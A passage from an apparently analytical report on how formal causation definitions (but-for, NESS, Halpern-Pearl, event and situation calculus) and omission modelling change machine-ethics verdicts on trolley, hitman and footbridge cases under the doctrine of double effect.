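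In the hitman case, the test correctly clears the agent, because the man would have died of the shot even if the agent had not pulled. But it also clears the hitman, because if he had not fired, the trolley would have killed the man, who would still have been dead at the end. A modeller can avoid this by checking an earlier moment. At time 2, just before the trolley hits him, the man is dead, but without the shot he would have been alive. HERA's equations don't include time, and Lindner and colleagues look only at the final state, so both approaches would need changes to make this comparison.

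Choosing a different moment does not help with the two levers. If the program removes either pull, the other still has the same effect at the same time, so neither agent is charged under the test. Sarmiento and colleagues make this point with two factories on a lake, one producing connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines. Either factory's waste is enough to pollute the lake beyond what a village's water plant can treat. If both start production at once, the village loses its water, but neither factory is a but-for cause.

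Lindner and colleagues deal with part of the problem. Their do-no-harm principle also covers combinations of skipped actions, so it rules out a plan in which one agent pulls both levers.

Their test for means works similarly, except that it removes effects instead of actions. In their example, a plan lights a room with both an electric light and a candle to make an object visible. Removing either source leaves the object visible, but removing both does not. However, the program can't simply remove every occurrence of an effect. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up as it began, and removing both presses gives the same result. Only removing one press changes the result.

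With this method, the program skips only actions in the plan of the agent it is judging, so it never skips B's lever pull when judging A, or A's when judging B. Both agents pass the do-no-harm test, although together they have killed a man.

### A necessary member of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", because the but-for test fails in such cases. Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is necessary for the sufficiency of some set of actual conditions, even if the outcome would have happened without it. For example, A's pull, the approaching trolley and the man on the side track were together enough for the man's death, but the trolley and the man's position were not enough without A's pull. B's pull does not affect this reasoning because it is not in the set. By the same argument, B's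 pull is also a cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues turn the test into a definition for their action language. To find the causes of an outcome at a given time, a program works backwards:

1. **Find a minimal sufficient set.** This is a set W of fluent values that hold at that time and guarantee the outcome, with no value to spare. For the outcome "the man is dead", W contains only that fact. If the outcome is that lever A or lever B is down, and both are, there are two such sets, one for each lever.
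2. **Find the events that made it true.** The program divides W into parts according to when each became true. For a part W₁ that became true through events at time t₁, it looks for a smallest set C₁ of those events such that S(t₁) ▷ C₁ ⊨ W₁. This means that updating the state at t₁ with the events in C₁ makes W₁ true. No smaller set of events may do so. Since the empty set is smaller, W₁ cannot already have been true.
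3. **Check that it lasted.** W₁ must hold at every step after t₁ until the outcome. If every part of W passes these checks, the events found are *direct causes*.
4. **Go back through the triggers.** If a direct cause is an exogenous event, the program repeats the search for the conditions that triggered it. The search ends at agents' actions and at facts about the initial state.

In the ordinary switch case, the search starts from the man's death and finds the event in which the trolley runs him over. That event required the trolley to be on the side track. It had entered from the junction while the lever pointed that way, and the lever pointed that way because the agent pulled it. The definition also lists facts such as the man's presence on the track as causes, but the pull is the only action among them. The language has no conditional effects, so the modeller has to write separate events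 for entering the main track and entering the side track.

In the hitman case, the collision fails the second step because the man was already dead when the trolley hit him. The shot passes because he was alive before it and dead from then on. Under the NESS test, the death is therefore charged only to the hitman. If the shot and the collision had happened at the same time, both would have counted as causes.

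| Rule | Hitman case: agent | Hitman case: hitman | Two levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | charged | charged | both charged |
| Chain rule (2015) | charged | charged | both charged |
| But-for test | cleared | cleared | both cleared |
| NESS test | cleared | charged | both charged |

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. In Wright's three-stage account of the legal process, a court first identifies conduct that could make someone liable, such as negligence, then asks whether that conduct contributed to the harm, and finally considers whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second stage is purely factual, and it is the only one Sarmiento and colleagues want their causal test to cover. In the factory example, the value of the medicines may well affect the moral verdict, but not whether the waste polluted the lake.

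The NESS test can still give different causes for the same events, depending on how the modeller divides the world into fluents. Suppose the trolley starts one step further back and B pulls one step after A, before the trolley reaches the junction. If both levers are modelled as setting the same points, B's pull changes nothing, and only A is a cause. Another model could give each lever its own fluent and have the trolley turn if either lever is down. Both levers are down when the trolley arrives, so there are two minimal sufficient sets and both agents are causes.

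Both arrangements occur in the examples of Sarmiento and colleagues. The medicine factory is not a cause when it starts after the speaker factory, because pollution has already passed the limit. In an electric circuit based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, any of three parallel switches can let current reach a person strapped to electrodes, and someone who closes a spare switch after another person has closed one still counts as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues reply that giving weight to who came first belongs to the last of Wright's stages. That is a reasonable defence of the circuit result, but their model of the factories builds the order into the factual stage. They objected to direct encodings because a verdict can be a product of the formalisation, and a dynamic encoding with a NESS test has a milder form of the same problem.

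### The definition as a logic program

Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into answer set programming. One part of the program computes what happens, and another derives the causes. The modeller supplies the story and a list of timed actions, and can reuse both parts of the program for a new problem without rewriting them.

A small change separates the program from the 2015 model in the hitman case. In 2015, an event terminates a fluent whenever the event occurs and the fluent's negation is among its effects:

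`Terminates(E,P,T) <- Effect(E,neg(P)), Occurs(E,T).`

The later rule adds the condition `holds(F,T)`, which requires the fluent F to be true at time T. A collision with a dead man does not terminate the fluent "alive", so the program finds no causal link from the pull to his death.

Further rules make an event a direct cause of any fluent value it brings about, for as long as that value lasts. However, an event can stop being a cause of a compound condition while the condition still holds. For example, if the power in the circuit stays on and the second switch closes at the moment the first one opens, the current keeps flowing, but the first switch is no longer a cause of it.

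Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the translation is *sound* (it derives only causes that the definition includes) and *complete* (it derives all of them). The proofs cover direct causes, indirect causes and the causes of events. They assume that the modeller writes each condition as a list of non-redundant alternatives. The proofs hold whether or not the definition itself is a good one.

The 2022 program cannot credit the agent with saving the five. They were alive from the start, so under the definition, they are alive because of the initial state, not because the agent pulled the lever. A program for double effect would need a definition of prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave for later work.

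### The dispute over Halpern and Pearl

The dominant definition of actual causation, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, repairs the but-for test by holding some other facts fixed. Suppose Billy, instead of standing ready, throws his rock too, but Suzy's reaches the bottle first. The but-for test again fails to count her throw as a cause. Halpern and Pearl hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

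Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, restate the latest version, known as the modified definition. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both actually hold.
2. There are other variables such that, if they keep their actual values while X changes, the outcome fails.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

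This definition can give the same charges as the NESS test in both trolley cases. In the hitman case, the modeller includes a variable for whether the trolley kills the man, which is actually false because he is already dead. If the variable is held false and the shot is removed, the man lives, so the shot is a cause. Removing the pull does not save him, since the shot still kills him, so the pull is not a cause. The two-lever case matches a standard example in which a dropped match and a lightning strike are each enough to start a forest fire. The two pulls together are the cause, and each is "part of the cause".

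Sarmiento and colleagues nevertheless reject the approach because they think a factual inquiry should not depart from the facts or involve policy choices. In the imagined situation, Billy throws and nothing gets in the way, yet his rock still does not hit. They quote Halpern's 2018 admission that in such cases "I am sort of violating the way the world works". Versions of the definition also differ on which facts a program may hold fixed, and Sarmiento and colleagues regard choosing between them as close to a policy choice.

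In the same remarks, Halpern defends the move by saying that it seems necessary to get the right results, and that he and his colleagues tried many other definitions. The modified definition also limits the modeller's freedom, because the modeller can hold variables only at values they actually had. The imagined situation is still just as strange, since Billy's rock fails to hit for no reason.

Defenders can also cite *Beyond But-for Test* (2026), which examines a version of the definition in abstract argumentation, the study of which arguments stand when some attack others. The paper proves that this version counts every single-fact but-for cause as an actual cause and adds causes that the but-for test misses.

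The NESS definition still involves some hypothetical questions. To check that a set of events is minimal, a program has to work out what the next state would have been if fewer of them had occurred. However, it computes only one step ahead and never suspends a rule of the model, so it departs much less from the facts.

A more practical worry is that the result depends on the model. Liu and Belle describe a robot that picks up object C and then object D, where the outcome is holding at least one of them. In a simple model, each action is part of the cause. To count only the first action as the cause, the modeller has to add variables stating which action brings about the outcome, which Liu and Belle say "seems cheating in some sense". The hitman case has the same weakness. If the modeller leaves out the variable for the trolley killing the man and writes only that he dies if there is a shot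 or a pull, the agent becomes part of the cause.

### Causes in a sequence of actions

Pearl himself, in a 2007 paper with Mark Hopkins, argued that structural equations are a poor fit for questions of actual causation in changing situations. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski (2018) instead define causes in the situation calculus, where a story is a sequence of actions. They first find the action that changed the outcome from false to true from then on. They then treat whatever that action needed to be possible and to have its effect as a new outcome, and repeat the search. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) describes the result as a chain of actions that build up to the final effect.

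This definition picks out only the hitman in the first case, because his shot made the man's death permanently true. In the second case, the modeller has to order the two pulls, and the definition picks out only the first pull.

Sarmiento and colleagues use their electric circuit to criticise Batusov and Soutchanski's definition. The first switch is closed at the start and opens as the second closes. The third switch and the power source close only afterwards. Under the NESS test, the causes are the closing of the second switch, the third switch and the source. As Sarmiento and colleagues read the definition, it makes the first switch's initial position a cause, although that switch was open by the time any current flowed. This reading depends on the order the modeller chooses for simultaneous events. If the first switch opens before the second closes, the definition makes the closing of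 the second switch a cause instead. Either way, the circuit shows why the language needs simultaneous events, and Batusov and Soutchanski themselves wrote that faithful models of the standard examples require time, concurrency and natural actions.

Beckers (2021) agrees with Sarmiento and colleagues that a program should not hold facts fixed in the way Halpern and Pearl do, but he formalises NESS in structural equations. Sarmiento and colleagues compare his causal paths to their own alternative sufficient sets. They prefer an action language because structural equations do not separate events from fluents. A program that uses structural equations therefore cannot distinguish causing a fluent to be false from causing an event not to occur, and the second relation is the one that matters for lives saved.

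Recent work has mostly stayed with the situation calculus. Liu and Belle's definition picks out the shortest opening stretch of a story that meets two conditions. The outcome must hold from the end of that stretch onwards, and it must fail if the program deletes the stretch and any later action that this makes impossible. This is simpler than Batusov and Soutchanski's recursive search, but it handles preemption badly, as Liu and Belle acknowledge. In the hitman case, it picks out both the pull and the shot, whichever came first, because deleting only one leaves the other to kill the man.

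*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) covers actions whose outcomes the agent does not control, and distinguishes what certainly causes an outcome from what possibly causes it. The distinction would matter if the lever sometimes jammed, but in the trolley stories it always works.

Khan and colleagues define causes in an existing version of the situation calculus that allows quantities to change continuously. A modeller using it could give the trolley a speed instead of moving it through numbered track sections. Their example is a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, and the rate increases to 100. The core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds, and someone fixes the pipe at 26. Under their definition, the cooling failure is the *primary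 cause*, because it began the phase in which the core crossed the threshold. By 26 seconds, the core would have reached only 685 degrees without the cooling failure and 555 without the rupture, so both would count as causes under a simple but-for test on the temperature at that moment. Khan and colleagues do not cover indirect causes.

Khan and colleagues also repair the but-for test. Their version removes the cause and any action it preempted, then checks that the outcome no longer occurs or that the story has become impossible. In the hitman case, the man lives if a program removes both the shot and the collision it preempted, which confirms the shot as the cause. The test works only if the preemption is already identified, so the program needs another definition to find the cause. Khan and colleagues therefore define the primary cause first and use the test to justify that definition.

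## Whether doing nothing causes the five deaths

If the bystander in the switch case leaves the lever alone, the trolley kills five people. Sarmiento and colleagues write that a model of the story has to represent the fact that "inaction would cause the death of five people". A direct encoding does this by listing five deaths as the effect of an action called "do nothing". But a program that applies their own definition of causation to a dynamic encoding finds that inaction causes none of those deaths.

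### A search that finds no action

The derivations in this section are this report's own unless otherwise credited. When the agent does nothing in the dynamic encoding, the program searches backwards from the five deaths. The trolley ran the people over because it had entered the main track, and it entered that track because the lever pointed that way when it reached the junction. The search ends at the initial state, in which the trolley was short of the junction, the lever pointed to the main track, and five living people stood on that track.

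No action can be among these causes, because the definition covers only events that occurred, and the program's list of the agent's actions is empty here. In such a program, an agent who does nothing can never count as the cause of anything, even in a story about a parent who lets a child starve.

Treating inaction as a cause of the five deaths may or may not change the verdict, depending on what the moral rule counts. One simple rule picks the option in which the agent causes fewer deaths, and another picks the option in which fewer people die.

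| What the rule counts | Pull | Do nothing | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused, direct encoding | 1 | 5 | pull |
| Deaths caused, dynamic encoding with the NESS definition | 1 | 0 | do nothing |
| Dead in the final state, either encoding | 1 | 5 | pull |

The two rules agree in the direct encoding and disagree in the dynamic encoding. In the second row, the count would be 1 against 0 however many people were on the main track. If the side track were empty, the count would be 0 for both options, so the rule would not recommend even a rescue that harms no one.

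Lindner and colleagues' planning model gives a similar split, in which do-no-harm permits only doing nothing and utilitarianism permits only pulling the lever. Every agent in the model has an *empty action*, with no preconditions and no effects. A plan made up only of empty actions always passes the test for harm, because skipping them would change nothing. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between doing and allowing matters to the do-no-harm principle.

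Their but-for test removes only actions. If it also counted *refraining* as a possible cause, it would compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the bystander had pulled the lever, and it would attribute all five deaths to the bystander.

The zero in the table comes from the formal language Sarmiento and colleagues use, not from Wright's NESS test. They explain that Wright's sufficient sets include negative conditions, things that had to be absent for the outcome to occur. "Nobody pulled the lever" looks like such a condition. Their language can express that the lever does not point to the side track, because that is the negation of a fluent, but it cannot list an action that nobody performed. Inertia keeps the lever where it was, and the definition traces its position to the initial state.

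### Three ways to change the count

A modeller could add an action called "stay". Sarmiento and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they recommend giving both options an effect on the trolley's movement. If the effect of staying is that the lever points to the main track, where it already points, then staying has no actual effect and causes no deaths. But if the trolley needs clearance to enter the main track and staying gives it that clearance, then staying is a cause of all five deaths, although the same people die at the same time.

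Whether doing nothing causes the five deaths also depends on when the model begins. If it begins with the trolley already rolling, Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander are treated alike, because neither has yet done anything. If it begins earlier, with the driver setting off, that action is a cause of whichever deaths follow. The driver then causes one death by steering away and five by failing to steer, while the bystander still causes one by pulling the lever and none by standing still. Under the rule that minimises caused deaths, the driver would therefore have to steer and the bystander would have to leave the lever alone. This matches Thomson's description of the two cases, in which a driver who does nothing kills the five and a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Sarmiento and colleagues represent each initial fact as the result of an unspecified earlier event, so their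 model leaves out whatever the driver did before it begins.

The third way is to treat failures to act as events. The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues cannot do this, since the agent must either switch or push. The paper nevertheless says that people can be responsible for harm they did not cause, as when someone fails to rescue a drowning child. It also asserts without argument that acting and failing to act do not carry equal causal weight.

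### Omissions as events

In 2018, Berreby and colleagues added omissions to the event calculus. Under their definition, an agent omits an action when three conditions hold:

1. The action is possible.
2. No event with higher priority displaces it.
3. The agent does not perform it.

Each omission is the failure to perform one action, so a bystander who could pull a lever, shout a warning or phone for help, and does none of these, commits three omissions. The program treats an action as unavailable immediately after the agent omits it, so that the same omission doesn't recur at every step.

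An omission does not change the state of the world, but the program treats it as causing the opposite of what the action would cause. If turning off a light causes it to be off, not turning it off causes it to stay on. This departs from the NESS definition, under which an event cannot cause something that was already true.

Under these rules, the bystander in the dynamic encoding causes five deaths by doing nothing. Pulling the lever would have stopped it from pointing to the main track, so not pulling causes it to keep pointing there. That position lets the trolley enter the main track, which leads to the collision. Counting only caused deaths now gives 1 for pulling and 5 for doing nothing, so the reversal disappears, even though the trolley moves exactly as before.

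Berreby and colleagues also offer tests that a program can use to adjust an agent's responsibility for an outcome. The program simulates other choices and asks:

- whether the outcome would have occurred if the agent had chosen otherwise and everything else had stayed the same;
- whether any other choice could have led to it;
- whether it was unavoidable without the agent's choice;
- whether the agent's choice made it unavoidable.

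In the dynamic encoding, the answers are no, no, no and yes both for the five deaths that follow from omitting to pull and for the one death that follows from pulling. Berreby and colleagues say that responsibility is stronger when a choice makes an avoidable outcome unavoidable, which is true of both options. If the trolley started further away, the bystander's first omission would not make the deaths unavoidable, because he could still pull later. The tests can therefore distinguish an early omission from one at the last chance to pull, but not killing from letting die.

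The program still records one choice as an action and the other as an omission, and a moral rule could use this label to give omissions less weight. Suppose a death caused by an omission counts *w* times as much as one caused by an action. Pulling then counts as 1 death and doing nothing as 5*w*, so the rule favours pulling when *w* is greater than 1/5. The direct encoding in effect sets *w* at 1, and the NESS count in the table sets it at 0. Any value above 0 favours pulling if there are enough people on the main track. Berreby and colleagues do not propose a weight. They say they want to model actions and omissions separately because philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters morally.

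### Credit for the people saved

A program can also score pulling the lever above doing nothing, without counting inaction as a cause of the five deaths, by giving the agent credit for rescues. Pulling the lever causes one death and prevents five, so it scores +4. Doing nothing causes no deaths and prevents none, so it scores 0. The difference is four lives, the same as when the program compares final states.

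Deciding whether doing nothing causes the five deaths requires a definition of prevention. Berreby and colleagues' 2018 definition keeps the basic idea of their 2015 one, that an event prevents another by breaking the chain leading to it while its other preconditions hold. Pulling the lever prevents the collision with the five under this definition, as it should. They use a separate term, *excludes*, for an event that removes the conditions for someone's choice.

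The definition, as printed, also counts doing nothing as preventing the trolley's collision with the man on the side track, although he was in no danger unless someone pulled the lever. Omitting to pull has the causal effect that the lever does not point to the side track. The trolley needed the lever to point there in order to hit the man, and he is standing where it would have hit him. Berreby and colleagues wanted to exclude such cases. They say that stopping a car does not prevent a collision if nobody is on the road, but their check covers only the last event in the chain, where the man's presence on the track satisfies it. If the program scores both relations, pulling gets +4 and doing nothing gets −4. Every life then counts twice, which doubles the gap between the two options but does not change their ranking.

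*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), by Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia, has omission, multiple actions and concurrency in its subtitle. The framework formalises ethical principles as methods for assessing actions and plans. A year later, Sarmiento and colleagues still left prevention to future work. They call it indispensable to ethical reasoning and say that an agent's failure to prevent a harm it could have prevented is relevant to the moral evaluation. Their definition of causation would have to cover prevention when several events happen at once and when an event has alternative sets of conditions.

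A program would need more than a finished definition of prevention to identify letting die. The definition would cover a bystander who pulled the lever, but not one who stood still, because he prevented nothing. To determine that he let five people die, the program must also check whether an action available to him would have prevented the collision, which requires simulating events that did not happen.

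Sarmiento and colleagues propose to study killing and letting die through another relation, *enabling*. In their example, a person who leaves a door open enables a robbery but does not cause it, because the burglar chooses to rob the house. This relation may help with cases such as assisted suicide, where another person takes the final step. It does not fit the bystander's case, because the trolley does not make a choice.

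### Killing and letting die

Foot's 1967 paper gives great weight to the difference between injuring and failing to aid, but she did not equate it with the difference between moving and keeping still. She remarked that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Allowing something, in the sense closest to the bystander's case, means not interfering with a sequence of events already under way. The dynamic encoding represents such a sequence well. A rule that discounts every omission is cruder than Foot's distinction because it would also discount the actor's absence.

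In *Killing and Letting Die* (1985), Foot based the distinction on rights. People have a right against interference and sometimes a right to help, but the first is usually harder to override. On this view, the man on the side track has a stronger claim not to be killed than the five have to be rescued.

Thomson objected in 1985 to using killing and letting die in this way because the bystander may pull the lever. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave up that judgment. She imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself, and argued that if he is unwilling to do that, he may not turn it onto the workman instead. Morality does not require him to give up his own life, so if he is unwilling, he must let the five die. She concluded that a bystander with only the original two options may not pull the lever either.

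Thomson's earlier view, that the bystander *may* pull the lever, conflicts with the rule that minimises caused deaths, but her later view gives the same verdict as that rule. Neither view exactly matches the comparison of final states, under which an act utilitarian program requires him to pull it.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that the distinction has any moral weight of its own. In *The Act Itself* (1995), a person allows an outcome if most of the ways he could have moved at the time would have led to it, and makes it happen if most would not. Nearly all of the bystander's possible movements, such as sitting down or waving his arms, leave the lever where it is, so he allows the five deaths if he stands still and makes the one death happen if he pulls. Bennett saw no reason why the number of alternative movements should matter morally. On his view, *w* would be 1 unless something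 else distinguished the cases, such as the agent's motive or the burden of helping.

His account can also classify keeping still as making something happen. In one of his examples, metallic dust hangs in the air of a sealed room, and if the man inside stays motionless, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on this account he makes the circuit close by staying still. Foot could accept this count of possible movements but deny that it is the right measure, since her distinction concerns what people can claim from one another.

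### Whether an absence can be a cause

Helen Beebee, a British philosopher, argued in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) that a failure to act cannot cause anything. This is a claim in metaphysics, separate from the moral question of whether letting die is as bad as killing. Suppose Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids while he is away, but this time she does not, and they die. People readily say that her failure caused their death. But the other neighbours did not water the orchids either, and the orchids would have lived if any of them had. The obvious difference is that people expected Flora to do it. Beebee argued that causation should not depend on such expectations or duties, so neither Flora's failure nor the other neighbours' failures caused the orchids' death, though they can still help explain it.

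The 2018 event calculus has the same problem. Suppose ten people can reach the lever. If the modeller gives each of them the action of pulling it, each commits an omission and causes the five deaths. If the modeller gives the action only to the bystander, the other nine commit no omission and cause no deaths. The program checks who could have acted, but the modeller decides whose actions to include, and may well decide based on who ought to have acted.

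Defenders of causation by absence can accept all these causes. The American philosopher David Lewis held that countless absences are causes and that people have no reason to mention most of them. People are just as selective about other causes, as when they blame a fire on a match without mentioning the oxygen.

The American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects* (2004) that ordinary causation often involves absences. Pulling a gun's trigger, for example, only removes a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the firing mechanism. Similarly, damage to the heart kills by depriving the brain of oxygen. Schaffer argued that if absences could not be causes, neither shooting someone nor damaging their heart would count as causing their death.

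The action language of Sarmiento and colleagues can handle the gun, because "the catch is not in the way" is an ordinary negated fluent that pulling the trigger makes true. The language therefore allows the absence of a catch to help cause a death, but not the absence of an action. Schaffer's examples support allowing the first but don't settle whether to exclude the second, because someone does pull the trigger. In the bystander's case, the chain starts with an absence that nobody brings about by acting.

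Whether doing nothing causes the five deaths does not settle whether it is wrong. A modeller who agrees with Beebee could leave omissions out of the causal search and still include a moral rule under which the bystander is wrong not to prevent the deaths. One who agrees with Schaffer could record the omission as a cause of the five deaths and, following Foot, give it less weight than a killing.

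## The footbridge case and how finely events are divided

Modelling the deaths as effects of the trolley rather than of the agent's action preserves the usual verdict on the switch case but can reverse the usual verdict on the footbridge case. Under the doctrine of double effect, the push is wrong mainly because the man's death is the means of saving the five. Whether a program classifies the death as a means can depend on whether the modeller represents the push, the collision and the death as one event or several.

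Even ordinary prose divides the switch and footbridge cases into events differently. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that moral dilemmas cannot serve as a benchmark for AI systems. They present both cases as lists of options. In their switch case, the agent diverts the trolley and the trolley kills someone. Their footbridge option is "Push the person off the bridge, thus killing them", which doesn't mention the trolley between the push and the death. The 2019 planning models have the same asymmetry.

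### A death inside the push

Lindner and colleagues give the tram a position in their switch model. Their footbridge model has no variable for the tram at all:

- **Variables.** The man is either on the bridge or dead on the track. The five are alive or dead.
- **Push** (action). Precondition: the man is on the bridge. Effect: he is dead on the track.
- **Advance** (exogenous event, at time 1). If the man is on the bridge, the five die.
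- **Goal.** The five are alive.

The man's variable cannot represent him as alive on the track, so he dies when the agent pushes him, before the tram advances. The values are like those in the switch case, so pushing leads to a total of 4 and doing nothing leads to −4.

Double effect forbids the push because the push has a value of −1 and fails the test for means. The test deletes a harmful effect from the agent's actions and checks whether the goal then fails. Without the effect "dead on the track", the man stays on the bridge and the five die, so the program classifies his death as a means.

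But a single fact records both that the man is dead and that he is on the track, so deleting it to remove the death also undoes his fall. The test shows that the rescue depends on something in that fact, but does not show whether it depends on the death.

### The same push, with the tram doing the killing

The models and verdicts that follow are this report's own derivations from the published definitions. Replace the man's variable with two, one for his place (bridge or track) and one for his life (alive or dead):

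- **Push** (action). Precondition: the man is on the bridge. Effect: he is on the track.
- **Advance** (exogenous event, at time 1). If the man is on the bridge, the five die. If he is on the track, he dies.

His place has a value of 0, and his life is worth +1 or −1. The final states contain the same deaths as before, and pushing still leads to a total of 4, but his death is no longer a means.

The program reaches this result too easily, because the 2019 definition deletes effects only from the actions in the agent's plan, and death is no longer an effect of the push. There is no death to delete, so the goal cannot fail. Under this definition, no harm that comes only from an exogenous event can be a means. Suppose an agent locks a man in a room that is filling with gas, because a hospital will use his organs to save five patients once he is dead. If the gas and the transplant are exogenous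 events, the program would classify his death as a side effect, although the plan depends on it.

A modeller can fix this by letting the test delete the effects of exogenous events too. The wider test identifies the death in the gas case as a means, but it still permits the push. If the tram fails to kill the man, he is alive on the track, and the five still survive because he is no longer on the bridge.

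Even without a later event that causes the death, the push could have two separate effects, putting the man on the track and killing him. Deleting the death leaves him on the track, and the five survive, so the death does not count as a means of saving them. The verdict changes because the modeller has represented the man's position and his death separately, which a direct encoding can do as well as a dynamic one.

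| Footbridge model | Is the death a means? | Double effect, if pushing is worth −1 | Double effect, if pushing is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push makes the man "dead on the track" (published) | yes | forbids | forbids |
| The push puts him on the track and kills him, as two effects | no | forbids | permits |
| The push puts him on the track, and the tram kills him | no | forbids | permits |

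The other conditions hold in every row, since the agent's goal is good and contains nothing bad, and the total is above zero. In the two finer models, the prohibition depends entirely on the −1 that someone assigned to pushing. Do-no-harm forbids the push in all three models, because the man would have lived if the agent had not pushed him.

The program's explanation can change even where its verdict does not. Krarup and colleagues generate explanations by finding *sufficient reasons*, the smallest sets of facts that are each enough to make a plan impermissible. If their method covered double effect, a robot using the published model could cite two such reasons, that pushing is bad and that the death is a means. In the finer models it could cite only the first, so its explanation would omit the objection that it is wrong to use a man as a barrier.

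These results concern the 2019 definitions. The abstract of the 2020 journal version, reprinted in *Felix Lindner Publications*, mentions no change to the test for means.

### One crash or two events

In the 2015 event calculus model, Berreby and colleagues keep the push separate from the death. The published run for the push goes as follows:

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | the agent pushes the man onto main section 2; the trolley runs on from section 0 |
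| 1 | the trolley runs on from section 1 |
| 2 | the trolley crashes into the man; the crash suppresses its next run |

The push itself passes the nature-of-the-act rule, since its only effect is that the man is on the track. But it violates a rule against any action with an undesirable consequence that prevents another undesirable event. The trolley's crash into the man is undesirable because it ends his life, and the same crash prevents the crash into the five because it ends the trolley's run.

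Berreby and colleagues write that the agent uses the onlooker's death as a means, and also that the crash stops the train. Their program represents only the second claim. Its output lists the crash into the onlooker as preventing the crash into the five, and it has no separate event for his death.

Now divide the crash:

- **Impact** (exogenous event). Preconditions: the trolley and a group of people are on the same section. Effects: the trolley is no longer on that section, and those people have just been struck there.
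- **Die** (exogenous event). Preconditions: the people are on a section and have just been struck there. Effect: they are dead.

Impact now has the priority over run that the crash had, so the trolley still stops at section 2. The man dies one step later, and the five survive.

The impact prevents the five deaths but ends nobody's life, so the program classifies it as indifferent. The man's death is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, because no event that threatens the five requires him to be alive. The rule on means applies only if a single event is both undesirable and preventive, and the model no longer contains one. None of the other printed rules applies, so the program permits the push. This result is also the report's own derivation.

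Pushing already has a neutral value in this model, so dividing the crash is enough to reverse the verdict, whereas the planning model also needs a change to the value of pushing. The program still permits using the switch, given the ranking of the trolley's movements that the published run requires, so it now treats the two cases alike.

A modeller who follows the advice of Sarmiento and colleagues would represent the footbridge push as only moving the man, and his death as an effect of the trolley hitting him. Both re-modelled versions do this. The advice prevents a program from wrongly treating pulling the lever like a shooting, but in the footbridge case it can also remove the program's basis for rejecting the push.

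### Two tests that ignore the split

The test for means in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* removes both the man's body and his death, so the push fails the test no matter how many events come between the push and the death.

The same paper sketches another definition of means, for planners, which gives the opposite answer on the footbridge. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect. A plan that consists of a single push has no later action, so nothing in it can be a means, even if the modeller lists the man's death as an effect of the push. Adding a later action would not make his death a means unless some action in the plan required him to be dead.

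Lindner and colleagues criticise this definition because it doesn't account for the fact that different actions may serve different parts of a goal, or that several actions may be a cause only in combination. The footbridge case shows a different, simpler fault. Under the definition, only preconditions of the agent's actions can count as means, but the rescue depends on what the trolley does.

### The closeness problem

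Philosophers knew about this difficulty before it arose in programming. Foot illustrated it in 1967 with an example about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the water behind him is rising, and the others can get out only by using dynamite. They might say they intend only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain where to draw the line. If they count anything very close to the agent's aim as part of it, they need a criterion of closeness.

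In the finer models, a similar excuse works for the man on the bridge. He can say that he intended only to put a heavy body in front of the trolley, and that the death came afterwards and did not help anyone.

Bennett supported this point with the example of a bomber who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. The plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war ends, and it would work just as well if they then got up unharmed. On a strict reading, the bomber does not intend their deaths, so double effect fails to condemn the kind of act that its supporters most often use to illustrate it.

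Broadening the definition of intention causes the opposite problem. Suppose a harm counts as intended whenever it is certain to follow from the intended means. The death of the man on the footbridge then counts as intended, because in these models anyone on the track in front of the trolley dies. But the death of the man on the side track also counts as intended, because a trolley that enters the side track always kills him, so the rule would forbid pulling the lever too.

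The American philosopher Warren Quinn drew the line differently in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, knowing that it will harm them. The agent need not intend the harm itself. The man who pushes wants the other man in the trolley's path, which is what kills him, while the bystander at the lever wants nothing from the man on the side track. Quinn also distinguished using people from removing them. An agent who pushes someone in front of a trolley benefits from his presence, whereas the cave explorers would be better off if the fat man had never come. Quinn held that using people is harder to justify than removing them.

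A planner could apply a version of this idea. It would forbid a plan that changes a fact about a person if the goal depends on that change and the change leads to harm to that person. In the finer planning model, deleting the man's move to the track makes the goal fail, and the move leads to his death, so the rule forbids the push even if pushing has a value of 0. It permits the pull, because the goal then depends on changes to the lever and the tram, not to a person. The modeller has to mark which facts are about people, but no longer has to make death a built-in effect of the push.

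The rule would also forbid some ordinary medicine. When a surgeon cuts open a willing patient to cure her, the surgeon changes a fact about her, the cure depends on that change, and the wound hurts her. The rule needs an exception for consent, or at least for harm that serves the victim's own good.

Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, notes that much of the debate over double effect concerns whether its distinction between intended and foreseen consequences can separate these two cases. She takes no side and proposes a different principle, the Kantian ban on using a person "merely as a means". The main obstacle to her proposal is the looping track case, where the man whose body stops the trolley seems to be used just like the man on the footbridge. She argues that turning the trolley there need not violate the ban.

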